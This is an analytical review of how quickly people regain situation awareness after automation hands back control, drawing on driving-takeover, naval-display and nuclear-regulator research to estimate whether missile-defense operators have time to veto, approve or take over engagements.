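Published averages also leave out some of the worst cases, because a driver who never reacts has no takeover time to include, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds also understates how much people differ. Liang and colleagues describe these figures as 520 takeover cases, but each one is a group average, and individual times must have varied more.

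### Time to understand

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding most directly, in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane highway, seen from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars, some visible only in the mirrors. After each clip, participants placed the cars on an overhead view of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

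Each person watched 24 clips, four of each length. Because some traffic is easier to remember, the researchers split the participants into two groups and showed both the same scenes, ending at the same moment but starting at different points. The group that saw the longer clip placed the cars more accurately in 20 of the 24 scenes and judged their speeds more accurately in 23.

People worked out the layout fairly quickly. Errors in the number of cars didn't fall significantly beyond 7 seconds, and errors in their positions didn't fall significantly beyond 12 seconds. Speed errors were still falling between 12 and 20 seconds. Since the longest clip was 20 seconds, the experiment doesn't show when they would have levelled off.

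Speed takes longer to judge because an observer can see a car's position at a glance but has to watch it move to tell how fast it is going. The participants' eye movements fit this explanation. In the first few seconds, they divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, and later they looked around less. Drivers also need to know other cars' speeds to predict what will happen next, so a person who has watched for 7 seconds may know where the cars are but still be unable to predict where they will go.

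Participants' sense of whether they had had enough time did not correlate significantly with their accuracy, although with about 30 people only a fairly strong correlation would have been detectable. This matters because someone who takes over has to decide when they know enough to act.

Lu and colleagues think their experiment may underestimate the time people need. The participants were at an engineering university, where people tend to have above-average spatial skills. They gave the clips their full attention, knew a test was coming and saw only cars that kept a constant speed and stayed in their lanes. But the test also required more than a driver always needs, since a driver can often ignore a car behind and has no reason to memorize every position.

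*Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) later tested how much of this picture a person needs to make the right decision. Its 32 participants watched similar clips, some of which ended with a stationary car directly ahead. They first chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing, and then reconstructed the traffic. Longer clips again led to better reconstructions. With clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75% to 80% of the time when there was one.

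Participants' decisions were only loosely related to their reconstructions. In scenes where a car blocked the left lane, participants left that car out of the reconstruction in 31% of the cases where they correctly decided to swerve right. Some of them may have seen the car but forgotten it by the time they had placed the others. Participants who judged speeds more accurately tended to make better decisions, but those who placed cars more accurately did not. People can evidently act correctly on an incomplete picture, but knowing the speeds, which takes longest, may be the most useful part.

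In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues tested whether drivers look for danger before it appears. Drivers did a task inside the car for more than a minute without looking at the road, then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. A hidden hazard is a place where something could go wrong but hasn't yet, such as a spot where a pedestrian might step into the road. Another group, which drove by hand throughout, detected nearly 40% more hazards than the 4-second group. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to match the group that drove throughout.

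Lu and colleagues' 2020 paper cites similar results from Vlakveld and colleagues. In Vlakveld's experiment, drivers played a game on a tablet until the takeover request. With 4 seconds of warning they looked at 29% of the hidden hazards, and with 6 seconds they looked at 47%, still less than half. Some of these hazards may have been hard for anyone to spot. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no comparison group that drove by hand throughout.

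The hidden-hazard experiments are closer to the task of a supervisor who must judge whether something is wrong. They also show most clearly why takeover time is a poor measure of recovery time. A driver can have both hands on the wheel after 2 or 3 seconds but still need at least 5 more seconds to anticipate danger as well as someone who never stopped driving.

### Why urgency makes people faster but not better

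In the experiments Zhang and colleagues combined, takeover time averaged 3.95 seconds when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when it was high. To explain the difference, they draw on research on ordinary braking, which separates a driver's ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. When drivers have time to spare, they check the mirrors and adjust their position before taking over, but they skip some of these steps under pressure.

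In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers had either 5 or 7 seconds before they would hit a stationary object. Liang and colleagues list average takeover times of 2.10 seconds for the shorter warning and 2.89 seconds for the longer one. Drivers given the shorter warning took over about 0.8 seconds sooner, but because they had 2 seconds less to begin with, they had only about 2.9 seconds left before impact, compared with 4.1 for the longer warning. They also braked and steered more abruptly.

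Lu and colleagues give the timing of the earlier steps in that experiment. On average, drivers looked away from their other task after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. A driver who acted after 2.1 seconds had probably not yet checked a mirror. They also cite an experiment by Mok and colleagues in which few drivers with 2 seconds of warning got safely past a hazard, while drivers with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better.

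A visible threat also narrows attention. In the 2020 experiment by Lu and colleagues, 48% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end of a one-second clip with no hazard, compared with 10% when there was a stationary car ahead. The researchers compare this to crime witnesses who stare at the weapon and fail to notice other things. The effect was strongest in the one-second clips, and with longer clips the hazard did not significantly affect how well people reconstructed the traffic.

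A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger rather than readiness. Training or fear can make people press a button sooner, but they may do so by spending less time checking whether they should.

### What happens after the first action

People don't regain normal control as soon as they take hold of the controls. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analyzed 37 people in a motorway simulator. The automation switched off every six minutes in one condition, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for at least 10 seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds after the handover. Their corrections then rose sharply and settled about 35 to 40 seconds after the handover.

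Drivers kept their eyes on the road more steadily when the automation switched off on a regular schedule, which suggests that expecting a handover helps. The 35 to 40 seconds is how long drivers took to steer smoothly again, not how long they took to understand the traffic, so it is more relevant to a manual takeover than to an approval or a veto.

Researchers have more recently studied how much time should remain after a driver's first action, which is called the takeover buffer. In a simulator experiment by Liang and colleagues, 57 drivers travelling at 100 km/h had 7 seconds to avoid a crash ahead by changing lanes. Safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds. But because everyone had the same 7 seconds, the drivers with the longest buffers were those who reacted fastest, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having more time from the benefit of being a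 quick or alert driver.

The effect of traffic is clearer because the researchers varied it themselves, testing an empty road and roads with 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometer. With the same time budget, drivers in denser traffic braked and steered harder and came closer to a collision. A time budget that is adequate for a simple scene may therefore be too short for a crowded one.

The 2025 review by Liang and colleagues does not settle on a single adequate time. Recommended time budgets in the experiments they list range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers tested different situations and judged success differently. Liang and colleagues also note that 7 seconds became a common choice after the experiment by Gold and colleagues, even though that experiment found that drivers had low situation awareness with that much warning. For the experiments with usable figures, Liang and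 colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. By that estimate, most of a sufficient time budget comes after the driver's first action.

More warning is not always better. The review cites evidence that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. It also proposes, but does not test, the hypothesis that performance rises with the time budget, peaks and then declines slightly as drivers lose focus or patience.

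On real roads, danger often keeps growing briefly after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars steered and controlled speed under their supervision. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the time left before a collision, at the current closing speed, was lowest in the five seconds after disengagement rather than the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

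Some of this delay is physical, because a car keeps closing on the one ahead until the brakes have slowed it enough. The figures therefore show that an intervention takes time to work, but not that the drivers misunderstood the traffic.

These drivers often received no request to take over. They were supposed to be watching the road and decided for themselves when to step in. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began doing so before the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou therefore could not measure takeover time from an alert, as a simulator experiment does. Most published takeover times leave out the time it takes to notice an unannounced problem.

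Most experiments also hand back control too soon to show the effects of long periods of supervision. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the car drove itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before asking the driver to take over. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites research in which longer automated drives made people sleepier and less engaged, particularly on monotonous roads. Zhang and colleagues could not include the duration of automated driving in their analysis because many of the experiments did not report it. The published times may therefore be too short for someone who has watched an uneventful display for hours.

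## Do trained operators at military consoles recover faster than drivers?

A trained crew probably takes its first action sooner than a driver. It is less certain that the crew understands the situation sooner, because a console makes some parts of that task easier and others harder.

Many of the drivers were reading or playing a game when the car alerted them to take over, so they had to look up and find the wheel. An operator on watch is already sitting at the display, has trained for this event and may well be expecting an attack. The operator also has help. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a Patriot control station with a crew of three: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator. A battalion-level post coordinates several such stations. Drivers also have to steady the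 steering after they take over, but the crew has no comparable task unless it takes over manually.

Operators are at a disadvantage mostly because their situation is harder to understand. The traffic clips in the driving research showed four to six other cars, while an air defense display can show dozens of aircraft. Operators see a symbol rather than the aircraft itself, and the identity assigned to it may be wrong. An attacker may also imitate a civilian flight or jam the radar, whereas other drivers rarely try to deceive. Braking is a sensible first response to most trouble on the road, but a missile battery has no comparable safe default.

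### What people miss on a naval display

Some of the closest measurements come from a research company, Pacific Science & Engineering. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) describes an experiment in which 35 members of the public watched a simulated display of aircraft near a warship, with about 50 shown at a time, moving at realistic speeds. Each 15-minute scenario contained about 36 significant changes, such as an aircraft leaving an air lane, suddenly losing altitude or crossing a range ring around the ship. Participants reported a change by selecting the aircraft and then what had changed about it. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank for 30 or 120 seconds.

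With a plain display, people took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching and 23 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption, counting only the time the display was visible. Another group, whose screen had a table that automatically listed each change, reported live changes in about one second. Clicking therefore took very little time, and people with the plain display spent nearly all of the 17 seconds noticing that something had changed and working out what it was.

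These averages exclude changes that nobody reported, just as average takeover times exclude drivers who never react. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that people without any aid missed as many as 48% of the changes that occurred during interruptions and 30% of those that occurred in front of them. About half of the changes were ring crossings, which are fairly easy to infer from an aircraft's position, so subtle cues can't explain all the misses.

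The averages are rough, with only about seven participants per display. A naval crew would surely do better than people who had practiced for 15 minutes, but the participants' task was simpler than a crew's. The experimenters had told them exactly which changes counted, and nobody had to decide whether to shoot. The 17 and 23 seconds cover only the start of recovery, which is perceiving a change and naming it.

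An earlier experiment suggests that people don't know how much they miss. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John gave undergraduates display tools comparable to those in Navy combat information centers. The students correctly identified 34% of the critical aircraft changes, and their confidence ratings fell by 26% after they tried the task. Participants who watched the traffic clips were also poor judges of whether they had seen enough.

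St. John and Smallman divide recovery into four stages: preparing for the interruption, remembering what one was doing, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. They think the third stage is especially hard on a map full of similar symbols. If several aircraft have moved, the operator must match each symbol to a remembered aircraft before judging whether any of them has turned or descended. In the 2005 simulation, selecting a symbol showed its identification number, but the operator could select only one at a time.

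Interruptions harm performance even when the display stays the same. Researchers often study this with submarine track management, in which people monitor the location and heading of contacts and classify them, as in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022). In *The Chronic Detrimental Impact of Interruptions*, Loft, Sadler and colleagues (2015) report lasting harm even though the display was essentially identical before and after each interruption. Some of the harm must therefore come from losing one's place. Advance warning helps with that. *Effects of a Warning on Interruption Recovery in Dynamic Settings* reports that people in a simulation of above-water warfare made better decisions after an interruption when they had eight seconds' warning of it. A missile crew can't count on any warning before an urgent radio call or a second missile.

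### Does more automation make recovery slower?

In those experiments, people did the work themselves until they were interrupted. In other experiments, researchers let a machine do part of the work and then make it fail, which is closer to the supervisor's position.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied this using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. After the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. They concluded that people lost awareness mainly because they had shifted from active to passive processing, reading the system's answers instead of working them out.

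*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment with 30 participants that separated four parts of a job a machine can take over: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Automating the last part helped most while the automation worked, but when it failed, people recovered less well if the machine had been carrying out the task for them. Automating the choice lowered workload and was associated with higher situation awareness, which does not fit easily with the 1995 result.

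Single experiments disagree, so a pooled analysis is more useful. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. ("DOA" is degree of automation.) More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but performance and awareness suffered more when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

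The size of the effect is less clear than its direction. Nine of the experiments measured how well people resumed the task by hand. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and their performance was −0.34, where −1 would mean that every increase in automation made recovery worse. The correlation was far stronger, at −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that analyzes information with automation that selects an action. That figure appears to rest on only two experiments, so it is tentative. If it is right, most missile defenses use the kind of automation that makes recovery harder, including Iron Dome, which chooses the intercept even when its crew approves each shot.

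The 2014 analysis used ranks, so it could not give the delay in seconds. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) provide a figure in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They trained 204 students to prevent conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control, with about eight aircraft in the sector at once. For half of the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged whether the two would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft higher. Both systems missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

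Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed, although they fixed about as many. That delay may do no harm in air traffic control, but destroyer captains report having 9 to 15 seconds for an entire decision. The delay would probably be shorter in combat, since the students were not under that kind of pressure and the driving experiments show that urgency makes people faster, but how much shorter is unknown.

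Higher workload made students less likely to resolve a missed conflict under both systems. Each point above a student's own average on a ten-point workload scale cut the odds by a factor of 1.75. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, it is bad news for air defense, where workload is highest during an attack.

### Do professionals show the same effect?

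Most people in the experiments behind the lumberjack effect were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support. Their awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

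Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed while the computerized procedures that supported the crew kept working. They also objected that the awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. There were only eight crews in each condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Operators also rated themselves as further out of the loop with more automation. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion.

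The objection about the valve matters most for missile defense. A broken valve resembles a launcher that jams while the computer correctly reports the fault, and good automation should help a crew deal with that. When a computer labels a friendly jet as a missile, the automation itself has failed, and the nuclear crews never faced anything like that. Their results are still a reason not to assume that professionals lose as much as students do.

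### What Patriot crews consider dangerous

The evidence here on operators of an actual missile defense comes from interviews. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. The 15 operators had an average of 2.9 years' experience, and the eight trainers had an average of 13. Each person ranked eight problems by how badly each problem could harm a mission. The table shows the average scores from 26 of the people interviewed, where 8 is the most harmful.

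| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Attentional tunneling (fixing on one piece of information) | 4.8 |
| Losing track of which mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Track identification | 3.8 |
| Automation bias (accepting the system's recommendation uncritically) | 3.0 |
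| One person handling both system settings and fire control | 2.8 |

The soldiers worried most about gaps in crews' knowledge. A crew member may know which settings to adjust after a given order, and adjust them promptly, without knowing how those changes affect the system's performance. Soldiers said they taught themselves much of this deeper knowledge, particularly on deployment, and that it took a lot of training beyond certification.

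Attentional tunneling is the most direct cause of delay. It usually starts when an operator can't decide what a piece of data means and keeps working on it while other tasks wait. A cluttered screen makes it worse. Drivers have to turn their attention back to the road from something else, while an operator who is tunneling is already looking at the right display but at too little of it.

Track identification received a fairly low score because several people and procedures check each identity. Soldiers expected trouble when the main communication link fails, or when they have to handle several tracks, system faults and incoming orders at once. In a large attack, which brings these conditions, the crew may hesitate, and every critical task takes longer.

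The low score for automation bias is harder to interpret, because self-report is a weak way to measure how common the problem is. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation without thinking is unlikely to notice doing so. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the danger so heavily in training that they would not simply go along with the system. The Army's air defense technicians, warrant officers who specialize in these systems, were more concerned about automation bias than other soldiers, but the groups were too small for a meaningful comparison.

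Drzymala and colleagues also found that Patriot operators seldom practice extended monitoring before deployment, where they typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time. The driving experiments rarely tested long periods of supervision either. Crew training therefore gives the least reassurance about an alert that arrives after many uneventful hours, which is also the situation researchers have studied least.

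### Recognizing a familiar pattern

Experience can also shorten recovery time, an effect that experiments on students could not show. The US Navy's research on tactical decisions under stress found that experienced commanders recognize familiar patterns quickly, without working through a list of options. The destroyer officer who immediately recognizes a ballistic missile from Yemen is doing this. Recovery may take only a few seconds when an object has such a distinctive track.

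Quick recognition works only as well as the pattern identifies the object. That depends partly on the track and partly on how many other things in the sky produce the same pattern. For example, a combination of speed, height and heading might appear in 95% of hostile aircraft but also in 10% of friendly or civilian ones.

| Situation (illustration) | Hostile aircraft that fit | Other aircraft that fit | Chance that a fitting track is hostile |
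|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy attack: 100 hostile, 10 others | 95 | 1 | about 99% |
| Tense but quiet month: 1 hostile, 1,000 others | about 1 | 100 | about 1% |

The commander sees the same pattern in both situations and recognizes it equally fast. Trusting it is almost always right in the first situation and almost always wrong in the second, and experience gained in the first would make the error more likely. Expecting an attack gives the commander an advantage over drivers only if an attack is under way.

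Exercises could have a similar effect. Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that repeated practice with large numbers of targets reduces attentional tunneling. But if nearly all of those targets are hostile, crews may also learn to assume that a fast inbound track is an enemy, and be unprepared for a friendly jet returning on the same path.

A misleading pattern also removes the crew's reason to keep looking. An operator who finds a track confusing knows that more time would help and may ask for it, but one who thinks he has recognized the track feels finished and may read later information as confirmation or dismiss it as a glitch. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down. In such a case, extra seconds help only if something prompts the crew to reconsider.

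### Timing a trained crew

None of these studies timed a trained crew taking over a realistic missile defense engagement. The Patriot interviews recorded opinions, the naval display experiments timed members of the public, and the nuclear crews were running a power plant. The closest figures are the 17 and 23 seconds that untrained people needed to find and name a change among about 50 aircraft.

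A trained crew alerted to a single ballistic missile would probably need much less time, but the same crew might need considerably longer to notice that the computer has misidentified one of those 50 aircraft. Participants in the experiment had a change to find, such as a turn or a descent, whereas a track that has been misidentified since it first appeared may do nothing unusual.

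## Is the time needed shorter than the time available?

An operator at the console usually has time to press a button, but less often has time to work out whether pressing it is right. Against rockets and close-in threats, most operators would not have time to work that out. Officers report having 3 to 20 seconds to decide about fast missiles and rockets. Experiments with drivers and simulated naval displays suggest that people who were not following a situation need roughly 8 to 20 seconds to understand it, and sometimes more. These ranges overlap, so whether an operator has enough time depends on how much people and attacks vary.

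### How nuclear regulators make the comparison

Nuclear power plants face the same problem at a slower pace. If a pump fails and operators have to start another by hand, someone must work out in advance whether they could do it before the reactor core overheats. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a method that compares the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the moment operators acknowledge a cue, such as an alarm, until action no longer helps. The time required covers understanding the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. For a missile crew, the time available is roughly the time budget, and the time required is roughly the recovery time plus the time to act.

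The regulator also requires a margin. NRC's 2007 guidance on responding to fires, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that an action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

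Plants need extra time because a drill leaves out things that slow people down in a real fire, such as smoke, a stiff valve or discomfort in a breathing mask. Experts in a 2004 exercise suggested that the time available should be twice the time a crew takes in a demonstration, although NRC did not make this a rule. By that standard, a destroyer crew with 9 to 15 seconds would have to finish a drill in 4.5 to 7.5 seconds, and an Iron Dome officer with 3 to 7 seconds would have 1.5 to 3.5. No published drill shows whether either can act that quickly.

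The doubling may not apply to such short times. Even tens of minutes count as relatively short in the fire guidance, and the NRC cautions that a simple pass-or-fail comparison may be impossible for times that short.

Engineers also use these comparisons to decide whether to rely on a person at all. A nuclear industry standard listed by GlobalSpec sets time requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or whether it must be automated. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article for process engineers, describes relying on an operator as impractical when only 10 seconds are available, and calls for an automatic response instead. Militaries keep people involved even when time is that short, partly because an automatic shot at the wrong aircraft is far worse than an unnecessary plant shutdown.

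### Why a mean is not enough

Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022), in *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, applied the NRC's method to an action nearly as short as a missile engagement. A worker at a nuclear fuel plant has to escape within 60 seconds of a toxic release. They estimated that escaping from a small room would take 31 seconds on average, with a 0.3% chance of running out of time. For an outdoor tank yard, where the worker has farther to go and must lift a heavy pin to open the gate, they estimated an average of 56 seconds with a standard deviation of 18 seconds, which gave a 41% chance of running out of time.

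The method counts mistakes separately from lateness. Franklin and colleagues put the chance of a mistake at about 20%, even with enough time, mainly because the worker might stay to finish a job that would be unsafe to abandon. Combined with the risk of being late, this gave a 53% chance of failure in the yard. A missile operator can also make the wrong decision despite finishing in time.

The three analysts estimated the workers' times instead of measuring them. Their separate estimates for the yard implied a 4%, 13% and 84% chance of being too late. An assumed time for a missile crew could be just as inaccurate.

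*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a well-measured average doesn't show how crews differ. To account for these differences, the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, because it fitted nuclear operators' completion times better than three alternatives did.

### The chance of finishing in time

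If the time needed is lognormal with median m and spread σ, the chance of finishing within a time budget B is:

chance = Φ(ln(B/m) / σ)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. When the budget equals the median, the chance is 50%. The spread, σ, describes how much people differ. At σ = 0.5, about two-thirds of people take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median.

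This example uses a median of 8 seconds and a spread of 0.5. The median comes from the hidden-hazard experiments, and the spread is close to that of the drivers who were reading. Neither figure comes from a missile crew. With 5 seconds available, the calculation is ln(5/8) / 0.5 = −0.94, which corresponds to a 17% chance of finishing in time. With 12 seconds, the chance is 79%.

The next table shows how the result changes with the median. A median of four seconds might be realistic for a crew that recognizes a familiar missile. A median of 20 seconds is about how long untrained people took to find and identify a change on a crowded naval display.

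| Time budget (illustration, σ = 0.5) | Median 4 s | Median 8 s | Median 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 67% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 12 s | 99% | 79% | 15% |
| 20 s | over 99% | 97% | 50% |
| 60 s | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

Differences in the median recovery time hardly matter when a crew has 60 seconds, but with 12 seconds they change the outcome from almost certain success to probable failure. Destroyer captains report having close to 12 seconds, so for them the largest uncertainty is how quickly a trained crew recovers, which nobody has published.

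In the middle column, a defense would have to allow about 18 seconds for 95% of operators to finish in time. Nuclear control room crews vary less than drivers, and NRC gives a spread of 0.28 for them. A smaller spread improves the chance of finishing in time only if the median is shorter than the time available. With a median of 8 seconds, it raises the chance of finishing within 12 seconds from 79% to 93%, but lowers the chance of finishing within 5 seconds from 17% to 5%. Allowing twice the median time covers about 99% of crews at a spread of 0.28, but only 92% at 0.5.

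The time budget also varies, since missiles differ in speed and radars detect them at different distances. Suh et al. (2021) find that a single estimate of the time available is inadequate for severe reactor accidents, whose course is hard to predict. The NRC warns that a single value understates the chance of running out of time. Suppose the budget has a median of 20 seconds and a spread of 0.3, while the operator's median is 8 seconds. The chance of being too late is then about 6%, compared with 3% if the budget were fixed at 20 seconds. With a median budget of 5 seconds, the same variation raises the operator's chance of success from 17% to 21%, because some attacks leave more time than usual.

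A weakness of the formula is that it treats the median as fixed, although people hurry when they have less time. The 17% is an estimate of how many operators would understand the situation within 5 seconds. More would probably press something in that time. Liang and colleagues use the term "rush control" for drivers who have to respond before they have worked out what is happening. But the experiments give little reason to think that hurrying improves understanding.

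### Which interventions fit the time

The verdicts below are for one threat and an operator who is at the console but was not following the track before the alert. "Judge" means most operators could understand the situation and complete the intervention in time. "Act only" means they could usually press the button in time, but not understand the situation first. "Borderline" means the answer depends on how quickly they recover. "Too late" means they could rarely complete the intervention in time.

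Each verdict also has a rating. A firm verdict has a wide margin or strong support from people who run these systems. A moderate one relies partly on assumed times, and a different but plausible recovery time could change a weak one.

| Defense or threat | Time to decide | Veto | Approval | Change of mode | Manual takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RAM and Phalanx | About 2 to 11 s (illustration) | Act only, at best; moderate | Act only, at best; moderate | Too late; moderate | Too late; firm |
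| Short-range rockets | Often 3 to 7 s | Act only; moderate | Act only; moderate | Too late; moderate | Too late; firm |
| Fast anti-ship missiles | About 9 to 15 s | Borderline; weak | Borderline; weak | Too late; moderate | Too late; moderate |
| Ballistic missiles aimed at land | Seconds, within about 2 min of warning | Borderline; weak | Borderline; weak | Judge, if the crew starts at the first warning; moderate | Too late; firm |
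| Slow drones or aircraft | Tens of seconds to many minutes | Judge, if the system does not fire at once; moderate | Judge; firm for drones, moderate for aircraft | Judge; moderate | Judge, for one or two tracks; moderate |

**C-RAM and Phalanx.** Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, writes that Phalanx, the ship's gun, is built to respond automatically, faster than a human can react. A presentation by Raytheon, the manufacturer, lists both "man-in-the-loop" and autonomous operation. Both descriptions can be true because the gun can also engage small boats and slow helicopters, which leave far more time than a missile one mile away. Against a supersonic missile at that distance, even a prepared operator may be too late to act. The conclusion for C-RAM is less certain because the 11 seconds come from assumed figures for a mortar bomb.

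Mosaic's *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018) puts Iron Dome's decision time against short-range rockets and mortars at less than 15 seconds. It describes five soldiers monitoring a fully automated choice, with no time for anyone to press a fire button. This understates how fast people can decide. Israeli officers describe making the decision in 3 to 7 seconds, and an operator told Israel Today that soldiers have to choose "in a flash" which rockets to intercept, to avoid wasting interceptors on rockets that are off course.

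A soldier can approve a shot that quickly, but has little chance to check the computer's prediction of where the rocket will land. An experienced officer who recognizes the trajectory may do better. If the median time to understand is 4 seconds, the formula gives a 67% chance of understanding within 5 seconds.

A crew facing a fast anti-ship missile has 9 to 15 seconds to respond. The formula gives it a 59% to 90% chance of responding in time if its median response time is 8 seconds, but only a 6% to 28% chance if the median is 20 seconds. A crew that immediately recognizes the missile could do better than either estimate. Changing the system's mode takes longer because it affects every other track too.

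Slower cruise missiles leave a crew more time to decide. In 2016, the Aegis system on the USS Mason detected, tracked and intercepted one in about 90 seconds, according to Stars and Stripes, but how much of that time was available for a human decision is unknown. If a subsonic missile leaves about 60 seconds, as in the earlier illustration, a crew would usually have time to judge whether to approve the shot.

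Against ballistic missiles aimed at land, the crew's best opportunity to act comes early. Two minutes of warning may be enough to switch Patriot to automatic, even if the later decision about a particular missile takes place in seconds. Manual takeover is much harder to fit into the time available, which is why Patriot crews relied on the automatic mode in 1991.

For slow drones and aircraft, the type of intervention can matter more than the speed of the threat. Suppose an aircraft is 10 minutes away and the system can fire 5 seconds after displaying its track. An operator who has to approve the shot can use most of the 10 minutes, but one who can only veto it has 5 seconds before the launch, plus any time in which the interceptor can still be aborted in flight.

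Whether a human can veto a shot in time therefore depends as much on the delay between a track's appearance and the automatic shot as on the threat's flight time. Manufacturers and militaries do not publish that delay, so the veto column is less certain than the approval column.

In all these cases, a salvo makes it harder for a human to decide in time, unless one decision can cover several threats. The calculations also don't estimate how often a timely decision would be correct.

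### When the operator was already watching

An operator who has followed a track since it appeared already knows where the object came from and what it has been doing. When the system prompts for a decision, the operator doesn't need time to catch up and only has to decide and press the button. This can make the time needed shorter than the time available when it would otherwise be longer.

Suppose a system tracks an aircraft for 20 seconds before requesting approval, then leaves the operator 5 seconds to respond. If the time needed to understand the track has a median of 8 seconds and a spread of 0.5, an operator who first looks when the request arrives has a 17% chance of understanding it in time. An operator who has watched from the beginning has 25 seconds in total, which raises the chance to 99%.

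In the formula, this means replacing B with B + a, where a is the number of seconds the operator has already spent actively following the track. An operator who faces the screen but thinks about another track gains little, and one who looks at a single symbol for 20 seconds may still not learn whether its label is right.

Paying attention earlier helps most with aircraft, drones and missiles that a distant sensor can detect. It can also help with Phalanx. A missile that reaches the last mile may have been on the ship's radar for a minute, so the crew could already have identified it and set the gun to automatic. Paying attention earlier doesn't help with a rocket fired from nearby, because there is no track to follow until shortly before the decision.

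Crews also can't watch everything closely for months. Nieberg reports that the USS Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times during a deployment of almost eight months, or about once every five days. The attacks were uneven, with long quiet periods. The ship faced 19 threats on one day in October 2023 and none on some other days. Its commander said that most of the crew's anxiety came after the first engagement, before they had learned the pattern of the attacks. Knowing that pattern could help a crew decide when to concentrate, but an attack that breaks it may come when they aren't paying attention.

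An operator who follows one track closely also has less attention for the others. With 50 aircraft on a display, the operator has to choose which ones to watch closely. If the system has given high confidence to a wrong label, such as marking a friendly aircraft as hostile or an incoming missile as harmless, the operator may choose the wrong ones.

### When the machine does not announce its failure

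The calculations so far assume that something alerts the operator. When the system mislabels an aircraft with high confidence, nothing alerts the operator to the error, so the time taken to notice it reduces the time left to intervene.

NRC handles this by reducing the time available, B, by the delay before operators receive and acknowledge a cue. If noticing takes d seconds, B becomes B − d. With a budget of 20 seconds, a median of 8 seconds and a spread of 0.5, an operator who gets an immediate alert has a 97% chance of understanding the situation in time. The chance falls to 67% if noticing takes 10 seconds and to 17% if it takes 15.

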